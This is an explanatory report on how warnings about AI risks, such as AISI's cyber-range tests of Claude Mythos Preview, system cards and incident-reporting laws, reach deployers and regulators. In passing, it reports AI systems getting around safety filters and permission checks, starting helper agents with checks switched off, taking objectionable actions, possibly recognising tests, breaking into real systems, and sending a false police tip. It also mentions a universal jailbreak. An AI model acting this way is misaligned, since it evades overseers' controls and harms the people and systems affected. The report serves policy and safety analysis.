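# How warnings about AI risks reach deployers, regulators and users, and whether they are acted on

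## From a test result to a protective action: the steps and the people involved

A warning about artificial intelligence tells people about a danger from an AI system so that they can act on it. Companies that train advanced models, and the institutes that test them, now regularly find that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, or that it has behaved in ways its makers did not intend. They can seldom remove the danger on their own. A company can restrict its own model, but it cannot update a hospital's software or control the next company that trains a similar model. They therefore have to warn others, who may never see the warning, or may misread it, doubt it or delay acting on it.

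A *finding* is a result about what an AI system can do or has done, whether from a test, an investigation or an incident. A *report* is a document that records findings and how they were obtained. It may include advice but doesn't have to. A *warning* is a message about a danger that its recipient can act on. *Uptake* is a change in what the recipient does because of the warning. Reading or believing the warning is not uptake. Actions the recipient would have taken anyway don't count either, which makes uptake hard to measure.

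### A finding from April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, examined how well the model could attack computer systems. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that the attack would take humans about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

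AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can take over a small, weakly defended network without further help once somebody has given it a way in and told it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would get through a well-defended system.

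Three successes in ten attempts is much less reassuring if the attacker can try again, because five independent tries at 30% each give an 83% chance of at least one success. In a real bank, though, the first failed try might alert the security team. Ten attempts are also a small sample, and the exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

Later tests showed that the ability had spread. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly by AISI and its American counterpart, placed it significantly below the most recent leading models, but TechInformed reported that it still completed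 the 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Moonshot then released the model's weights, the trained parameters that let other organisations run it on their own machines. Restricting Mythos Preview had given defenders some months before a model with this ability became openly available.

The second change concerned defences. On 1 December AISI reported on "Zero Energy", a much harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This only partly answers April's open question. The models were different, AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a router error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

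### Who knows what, and who can do something about it

The *developer*, the company that trains a model, usually knows most about it. It has the model, the training records and the results of internal tests, and it can delay a release, restrict access or add safeguards. An *evaluator*, inside or outside the developer, tests models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. It knows what a model did under particular conditions, and its main power is to tell people. A *deployer* uses a model in its own product or work. It knows its customers and systems far better than any developer, and it can limit what the model can access, assign someone to check it, or change supplier. A *regulator* knows the weak points of the industry it supervises and can demand changes there. *Users* know what they use a product for, and can change how they use it but not the product itself.

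*Intermediaries* between these parties pass on, check or translate findings. AISI, for example, said in its May post that it tracks the progress of cyber capabilities to inform governments, then works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publish advice for businesses.

The April finding doesn't fit these roles well, because a bank can be at risk from Mythos Preview without using it or any other AI. The danger comes from someone else using a model to attack the bank's network. A warning sent only to Anthropic's customers would not have reached most of the organisations at risk.

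On 15 May 2026 (the date given by Regulation Tomorrow, 2026), the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury published a joint statement on what the firms they regulate should do. The version on the FCA's website calls for boards to understand the risk, for spending to take account of systems whose makers no longer support them, and for firms to find and fix more flaws, faster. It also covers suppliers, open-source software and recovery after an attack. The simulated attack began with the intruder already inside the network, so the most direct defences against it are probably limiting who can reach what within the network and having someone read the logs.

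A ministry can defend its own computers, much as a bank does, and it can also urge others to protect theirs. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test copy of its own research platform for errors. The team found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter dated 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister asked business leaders to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate for basic security), follow the NCSC's advice and sign up for its alerts (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026).

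Ordinary users are furthest from the finding. AISI and the ministers wrote for organisations, so individuals have to adapt the same basic advice for themselves by installing updates, replacing weak passwords and keeping backups. These steps are sensible but limited, since users can't repair their bank's network. A user who reads that Claude can take over a company might instead stop using it to draft emails, which would change their behaviour without protecting anyone.

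### Six steps, and what they multiply to

For the bank to be safer because of what AISI found, six things have to happen.

1. Somebody sends a warning. AISI published its result, and Kendall and Jarvis turned it into requests.
2. The bank receives it, meaning that a person there looks at it. An open letter to every business leader in the country can easily end up on nobody's desk.
3. That person understands it, including the fact that the simulated network had no defenders.
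4. They believe it. A reader can accept that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and still doubt that this matters to a bank with a night shift of security analysts. Others doubted the alarm in general: The Record reported the caution of Bruce Schneier, a well-known security technologist, that early claims risked overstating the immediate threat.
5. The bank decides on an action, for example to retire an old payments server, and gives it a budget and a date.
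6. Engineers carry the decision out, and the old server really does go off the network.

Suppose that 80% of recipients get through each step, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at the next. The share that gets through all six is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. Perfecting a single step, say by writing a letter that every reader understands, raises this only to 33%. For 80% of recipients to end up protected, each step would have to work about 96% of the time.

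The 80% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the steps are not independent. A bank with a strong security team is more likely to notice the letter, understand it and have people who can do the work, so successes cluster. If the same 80% of banks succeed at every step, the overall figure is 80%. If different banks fail each time, it can drop to zero, because six groups of 20% can cover every bank. A warning that nobody sends fails for all recipients at once. It is more useful to measure the share of banks that complete each step among those that completed all the earlier ones, such as the share that believed the warning among those that understood it. These conditional rates can be multiplied however the steps depend on each other. The calculation does show that a process can fail most of the time even when each step usually succeeds.

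### Two models from older research on warnings

The six steps condense two models that researchers built for other dangers. The first is the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP, which Michael Wogalter and others introduced in 1999 from research on product labels, signs and workplace hazards. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes its parts. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The message must then pass through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it results in behaviour. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) divided attention into two stages, switching to the warning and then staying with it long enough to extract the information. An executive who opens AISI's post but closes it at the first chart has completed only the first stage.

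C-HIP is mostly useful for diagnosis. If a warning changed nothing, an investigator can use the model as a list of places to look and to distinguish faults that look alike from outside. A bank that never opened the letter and a bank that read it but distrusted ministers both did nothing, and a clearer letter would help neither. Wogalter and colleagues observed that studies of warnings often use different measures, such as people's own judgments or what they recall, and little research has compared these methods. A survey in which 90% of security chiefs remember the AISI result would measure attention and memory, but not how many servers anybody had repaired.

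The second model comes from research on floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and chemical releases. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) starts from the observation that people respond to what they see, such as a funnel cloud or neighbours packing the car, as well as to official messages. People can't see some hazards, such as ionising radiation, so they depend on being told about them. The same is true of an AI model's performance in a government test, because the bank's network looks no different afterwards. However, news that a rival has been attacked, or is spending heavily on defence, would affect the bank much as the sight of neighbours packing affects a household.

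Lindell and Perry then examined the decision itself, which C-HIP treats briefly. They described five questions that people typically work through: Is there a real threat that I need to attend to? Do I need to protect myself? What could I do? Which of those options is best? Do I have to do it now? People who cannot answer a question look for more information, and may keep looking until it is too late. Their answers depend on how they see the threat, whether they think the available actions work and what they think those actions cost, and how they see the other parties, including who they think is responsible for protection. The perceived threat usually matters, but Lindell and Perry concluded that the other perceptions sometimes matter more. People also don't always carry out what they decide; some who had decided to evacuate stayed because they had no car.

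The April finding bears mainly on two of the five questions, whether the threat is real and whether to act now, because most banks already had answers to "what could I do?" and "which is best?". Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that the steps against AI-driven attacks were the same ones recommended against ordinary attacks, and the financial authorities noted that they were not introducing new expectations. In December, after Zero Energy, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also acknowledged that his advice was not new. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the urgency had changed. His requests included dealing with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Since the advice was not new, uptake is hard to detect, as a bank that repairs a flaw in June may be responding to AISI or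 just following its usual schedule.

Lindell and Perry also added the warning network, in which a message can go straight from its original source to the people at risk or through others who relay it. Many recipients get it both ways, and when the versions conflict, they stop to work out which is right. Two letters about the April finding give a small example. Kendall and Jarvis wrote on 15 April that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed. Six days later, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), a letter from the communications regulator Ofcom to operators of essential services, cited AISI for a model that was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI itself had reported continued improvement on short, self-contained hacking exercises and significant improvement on multi-step attacks, so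 each letter had some basis. An operator who received both would have had to open AISI's report to find out why they differed.

### Why warning an organisation differs from warning a person

Lindell and Perry wrote about households, and C-HIP describes a single receiver. A person who hears a flood warning must understand it, believe it, decide what to do and carry out most of the action. In a bank, these steps are divided among different people. An analyst understands AISI's report, the head of security has to believe the analyst, the board decides on funding, and a supplier may have to do the repair. Each handover is a new warning, with its own source and its own chance of getting lost. If the analyst's six steps end in a memo to the board, which then has six steps of its own, the illustrative 26% falls to about 7%.

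Wogalter and colleagues partly allowed for this by drawing on an earlier scheme in which safety information passes from manufacturer to distributor to employer to worker, and feedback passes back the other way. In that scheme, the employer receives safety information and gives its staff safety rules. A bank's employees may never hear of Mythos Preview, but the bank's new requirement that they log in with a passkey is enough to protect them.

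Organisations have advantages too. A large bank pays people to read warnings and can rehearse its response to an attack, which few households do. Its disadvantage is that warnings about AI capabilities, like those about earthquakes, come without a deadline. Lindell and Perry found that people put things off even when a hurricane has an arrival date, and they judged procrastination to be a more severe problem for hazards without one. An outside authority can supply some of the missing pressure, but compulsion works only if someone keeps checking, which Lindell and Perry thought was rarely feasible. It is more feasible for a regulator writing to operators that it already supervises. Black ended her letter by telling operators that Ofcom would contact them to review their progress and where they needed to do more.

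## Published reports on models and who can use them

Most findings about an AI model first become public in documents its developer publishes. The best known is the *system card*, which describes how the developer tested the model, which risks it found and what safeguards it added. Anybody can download one, including the security team of a bank that doesn't use the model. But developers write system cards for many different readers, so the team may have to search for a long time to find something it can act on.

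### What developers and evaluators publish

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its release announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the system card and an outside evaluator's summary all have that date. Deployers other than early testers therefore got the documents and the model on the same day, and a company that switched that morning had no time to read them first.

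A system card covers one release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 deals with subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's behaviour when it works unsupervised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an update of 7 October, is by contrast a website with a separate page for each subject. A company building an email assistant can go straight to the page on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email.

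A *risk report* covers several models and assesses the danger they pose together. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, the part on misaligned models (those whose behaviour departs from what their makers intended) rests on eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. System cards rely on this reasoning. In a card dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card refers to the August report for the discussion, so a deployer who wants the full reasoning has to open a second long document.

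Outside evaluators usually publish much narrower reports. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and received no payment. It examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said it was not verifying compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assessing the model's alignment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of the then-unreleased GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes such evaluations as partly a way to try out arrangements for outside testing.

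Developers sometimes leave information out of published reports deliberately. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, which a card for a single release can easily leave out.

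### One result in a card of more than 200 pages

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organisations. Among other things, Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

In the executive summary, on the second page of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic compares the model with two thresholds from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model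 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the model with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

Page 15 summarizes the evidence, and pages 17 to 32 describe the tests, some run by people and some automated. In one automated test, the model predicts whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will still package their contents. The 16 pages of tests make up about 8% of the document, whose last listed section begins on page 210. Anthropic devotes 27 pages to the model's welfare and about 40 to its general abilities.

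The result mainly informs Anthropic's own decision about safeguards. A company that uses Fable 5.1 to answer customers' questions about parcels can do very little with it, but a drug company learns that the safeguards may block legitimate biology work and can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for looser ones. If Anthropic accepts the application, the drug company's staff will be using a model that could help with a known weapon, so it would be sensible to limit the number of accounts and keep logs. The executive summary doesn't give this advice, and the company would have to work it out from the definition of CB-1.

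Anthropic's August risk report has a section on an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. If the verdict changes in a later card, the reason could therefore be a more capable model, a different threshold or both.

Findings about a model's everyday behaviour are often easier for deployers to use. While using Mythos 5.1 internally, Anthropic found that the model rarely got around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely started helper agents with those checks switched off. Together, these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A deployer can respond by enforcing permissions in its own systems, where the model can't change them.

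Even a low rate of unwanted actions can add up over a large number of tasks. OpenAI reported a rate of 0.00251 for actions by GPT-5.6 Sol that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gave this rate as 1 in 400 tasks. A company that gives the model 10,000 coding tasks a month should expect about 25 such actions a month, if its tasks resemble the OpenAI employees' tasks used in the test.

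### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test what a model is able to do before adding safeguards, and what users can get it to do afterwards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish both results. The first shows how much harm the model could do if somebody defeats the safeguards or steals the model, while the second helps show whether the safeguards work. If a company publishes only the second result, readers can't tell whether a model that seems safe is refusing dangerous requests or lacks the knowledge to answer them. If it lacks the knowledge, the same safeguards might fail on a more capable successor.

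Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are now old. They measured knowledge with weapons-related chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with fewer than 15%. Both measures are needed to see that o1 knew about as much as GPT-4o but, like Gemini, mostly refused, so its safety depended heavily on its safeguards.

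Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that the example has weaknesses. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the knowledge questions in place of a proper test. The cut-offs they used to sort the models, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. Answering chemistry questions is also very different from helping somebody to make a weapon. Their main point doesn't depend on these numbers, though.

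Results from testing a model with its safeguards in place are hard to interpret because they depend on how hard the testers tried. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, AISI's experts spent six hours attacking its safeguards and found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that lets users get around them. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not verify the final version. Deployers knew that the model was dangerous without its safeguards and that an earlier set had failed, but they had only OpenAI's own tests of the safeguards they received.

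Results obtained without safeguards can mislead deployers by making a model seem more permissive than it is in production. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra protections it uses in production, and the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A security company reading this might expect an unusually permissive product. However, Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The company would get different answers from the ones it had read about, and would probably need to join Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals to use Opus 5.5 for this work.

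A model's name can be ambiguous. The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes the product offered to vetted customers as having looser safeguards, but its explanation of the tests describes Mythos 5.1 as having none. A vetted customer should therefore check which version produced a result before assuming that its own version will behave the same way.

### How much developers disclose

The thresholds in system cards come from *safety frameworks*, policies in which a developer states in advance which abilities it considers dangerous and how it will respond to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Most of the criteria were based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

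A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 51%. Most of the room for improvement was in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). The best practices there added up to 75%, while the median was 20%. For analysing risks, the best practices together reached only 28%, so copying competitors would help much less, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to do it well. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A deployer whose product depends on one model therefore can't tell from the framework what would make the developer withdraw it.

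Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, so the 18% does not measure the precautions companies actually take, which may exceed their promises or fall short of them. The scoring criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this paper, and other specialists might choose or weight them differently. Still, the low scores show that outsiders would struggle to hold most companies to their frameworks, even though laws in California and the European Union now refer to these documents.

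The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about building, releasing and monitoring their models. Its December 2025 edition, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found that average openness had fallen since 2024. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and what effects they have after release. Information about use and effects would probably help deployers most, since it concerns what happens to organisations like them.

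Published test scores also have gaps. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the records. A score with a missing setting may still be correct, but readers can't find out why it differs from another.

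Reuel and colleagues built a tool to make these problems visible. An *Evaluation Card* combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model, and traces each score back to its source. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, is its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500. The tool also marks whether the record contains the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or somebody else reported the result, and whether the result is comparable with others.

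The tool has one view for researchers and another for policy readers. An official considering a model for a benefits office could see that only the developer had reported its high score, or that an outside group had got a lower one. She could then ask for an independent test before buying. The card wouldn't show how high a score must be for the model to be good enough for the office, or to be dangerous. It also draws on published records, so results that a developer keeps private will not appear.

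### A short card compared with a longer report

More disclosure usually makes a document longer, so a card that serves as a permanent record may not work as a briefing for a busy deployer. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns developers' documents into trading cards, lists GPT-6 Astra's card at 28,000 words, which would take almost two hours to read at 240 words a minute. Some readers want the detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews system cards, complained about OpenAI's shorter document in *GPT 5.5* and doubted that its tests would catch new dangers. But in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) he wrote that much of a card has to be there "in case something goes wrong", and that he did his best to skip the parts that looked as expected.

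In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a shorter format. Their card describes a particular use of AI, such as face recognition at a supermarket checkout, rather than a general-purpose model. It lists the benefits, the risks with possible remedies, the data and models used, and where to report problems. A code on the card links to the full report. Three focus groups with 12 people helped design it.

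The researchers then recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and race. Each person completed two tasks, one about the checkout and one about a system that reads number plates in a car park. They used a card for one task and a longer report with much the same information for the other. Developers and compliance experts wrote emails to an ethics committee to recommend or oppose the system. Ordinary people wrote to the organisation using the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

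| Average result | Developers | Compliance experts | Ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability of report (out of 100) | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of card (out of 100) | 67 | 69 | 63 |
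| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The card raised the emails' ratings by more than a point on average and cut the time taken by 17% to 25%. Ordinary people using the card wrote higher-rated emails than developers or compliance experts using the report. The experts also benefited from the card, so the longer report being too technical for the public can't be the only reason it did worse.

Some participants found the card too simple. One developer wrote, "I can't help but think there may be something missing in the big picture". Others preferred the report because it gave them more material for a thorough recommendation. Bogucka and colleagues concluded that cards should not replace detailed reports, especially where a company must prove it complies with the law. They also cited an earlier experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand but trusted the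 AI slightly less.

The ratings measured how well people argued, not whether they made the right decision, so a well-argued email in favour of a harmful system could still score 5. An email earned points for being specific, making a clear recommendation and discussing risks and remedies. The card sets out risks and remedies side by side, which may have helped people write what the raters were looking for. The systems were hypothetical, and nobody had to pay for a safeguard or give up a useful product. People took under ten minutes on average to read the material and write the email, so even the longer report must have been far shorter than a 28,000-word system card.

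No study appears to show that a published system card, risk report or summary card led deployers to take a protective step they would not otherwise have taken. Stelling and colleagues examined what companies promise, and Reuel and colleagues examined what they publish. Bogucka and colleagues came closest to measuring a decision, but their study ended at the email. Researchers could measure uptake by giving some companies only the system card for a new model and others both the card and a short version, then comparing the permissions each group grants the model and the checks each group puts in place.

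## Reporting dangerous capabilities and incidents to governments

Unlike a bank that downloads a developer's system card, a government can demand information the developer chose to leave out. It can also order the developer to make changes, or pass a warning on to hospitals and banks that have never dealt with the developer. By December 2026, laws in California and the European Union required developers to report certain incidents, and laws in New York and Illinois were about to take effect. The United States had no federal law that clearly required such reports.

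An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. A test result showing that a model could cause harm is a finding about a *capability*, which developers report under separate rules, if at all. AISI's April test of Mythos Preview would not have counted as an incident under any of these laws because it took place on a simulated network and harmed nobody.

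### What developers must report, to whom and by when

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to a September guide to American disclosure law by CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster.

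Californians cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services may share them with other state bodies or the federal government. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out identifying details. A hospital could learn from the summary that developers had reported two critical incidents, but probably not whether it uses any of the models involved.

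New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a Center for European Policy Analysis comparison of reporting rules, found that both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition of an incident. In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

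In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", with possible remedies, "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, has specific deadlines. Officials must protect trade secrets in these reports. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

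| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
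| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers that sign the Code also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

All these periods start only once the developer knows about the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. If a 15-day rule had applied, Anthropic might well have met it, even though the police had had the tip for more than two months.

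### Why most of the 2026 cases fell outside the definitions

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

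"Catastrophic" means that one incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the real State Department. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and nobody reported damage close to a billion dollars. Deception is the only remaining part of the definition that could apply, and a developer can argue that its model deceived nobody, or that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer is also the first to judge this, since the state may not know that anything has happened. Fischer and Presta concluded that no breakout had clearly met the definition. Most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, so the data-breach laws that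 every American state has would not have required reports of them.

The definition could have been wider. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 included cases in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The visa applications would have been more likely to qualify under that wording. But a wide definition can also produce too many reports. Anthropic's monitoring found models getting around permission checks in only a tiny fraction of outputs, but there are so many outputs that officials would still receive a lot of reports and might miss the serious one.

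The European definition also depends on consequences. An incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack arguably had none of these consequences. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

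OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The case could depend first on whether OpenAI had to file a report at all, and only then on what the report should have contained. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the reporting system doesn't cover such an attack. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's requirements. The outcome also matters to other developers, because lawyers will advise them not to report if filing an incomplete report leads to an investigation and filing nothing doesn't.

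### Reporting a capability before anyone gets hurt

A report about a dangerous capability can give governments time to prepare, but existing rules mostly require such reports on a fixed schedule or around a model's release. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Around the time they release a model, signatories of the European Code give the AI Office a report on the model and its risks.

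About three months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and Kimi K3's appearance in July. If a company made a finding just after sending one quarterly summary and held it for the next, the delay could use up most of the head start that defenders had. According to CNA, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule.

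*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader system in which developers would report safety test results, actual harms, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities such as deception or skill at cyberattacks. They would also report what they had done about the risks. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive this information, but only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how developers train their models. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive them, which would give companies a reason to join.

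Under that condition, a developer that stays out would not hear about a danger its own model might share. Banks and other organisations at risk are not regular recipients either, so they would depend on a government or developer to warn them. Kolt and colleagues thought a government recipient would need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence. They suggested sending findings about biology to a biosecurity agency and findings about hacking to a cybersecurity agency.

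Developers sometimes report capabilities without a general legal duty to do so. On 2 December, the White House's cyber office and two federal agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. They urged faster upgrades but did not name the affected systems. A bank's security team could therefore use the announcement to press its board for faster upgrades, but not to identify which systems to replace. Companies may also find this kind of discovery easier to report than most because it demonstrates the model's mathematical ability, while reporting that a model escaped from a test would reveal that the company lost control of it.

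Two proposals from November would go further. Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would also have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours, so the warning would not depend on the developer. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says the bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting. The government could block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only for a near-term risk on roughly the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic.

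On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that, according to Random Lengths News, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development, and a power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Neither these recommendations nor Anthropic's bill was law when it appeared. If Congress passed the bill as drafted, it could displace some of the reporting rules that California wants to expand.

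### The federal instructions of October 2026

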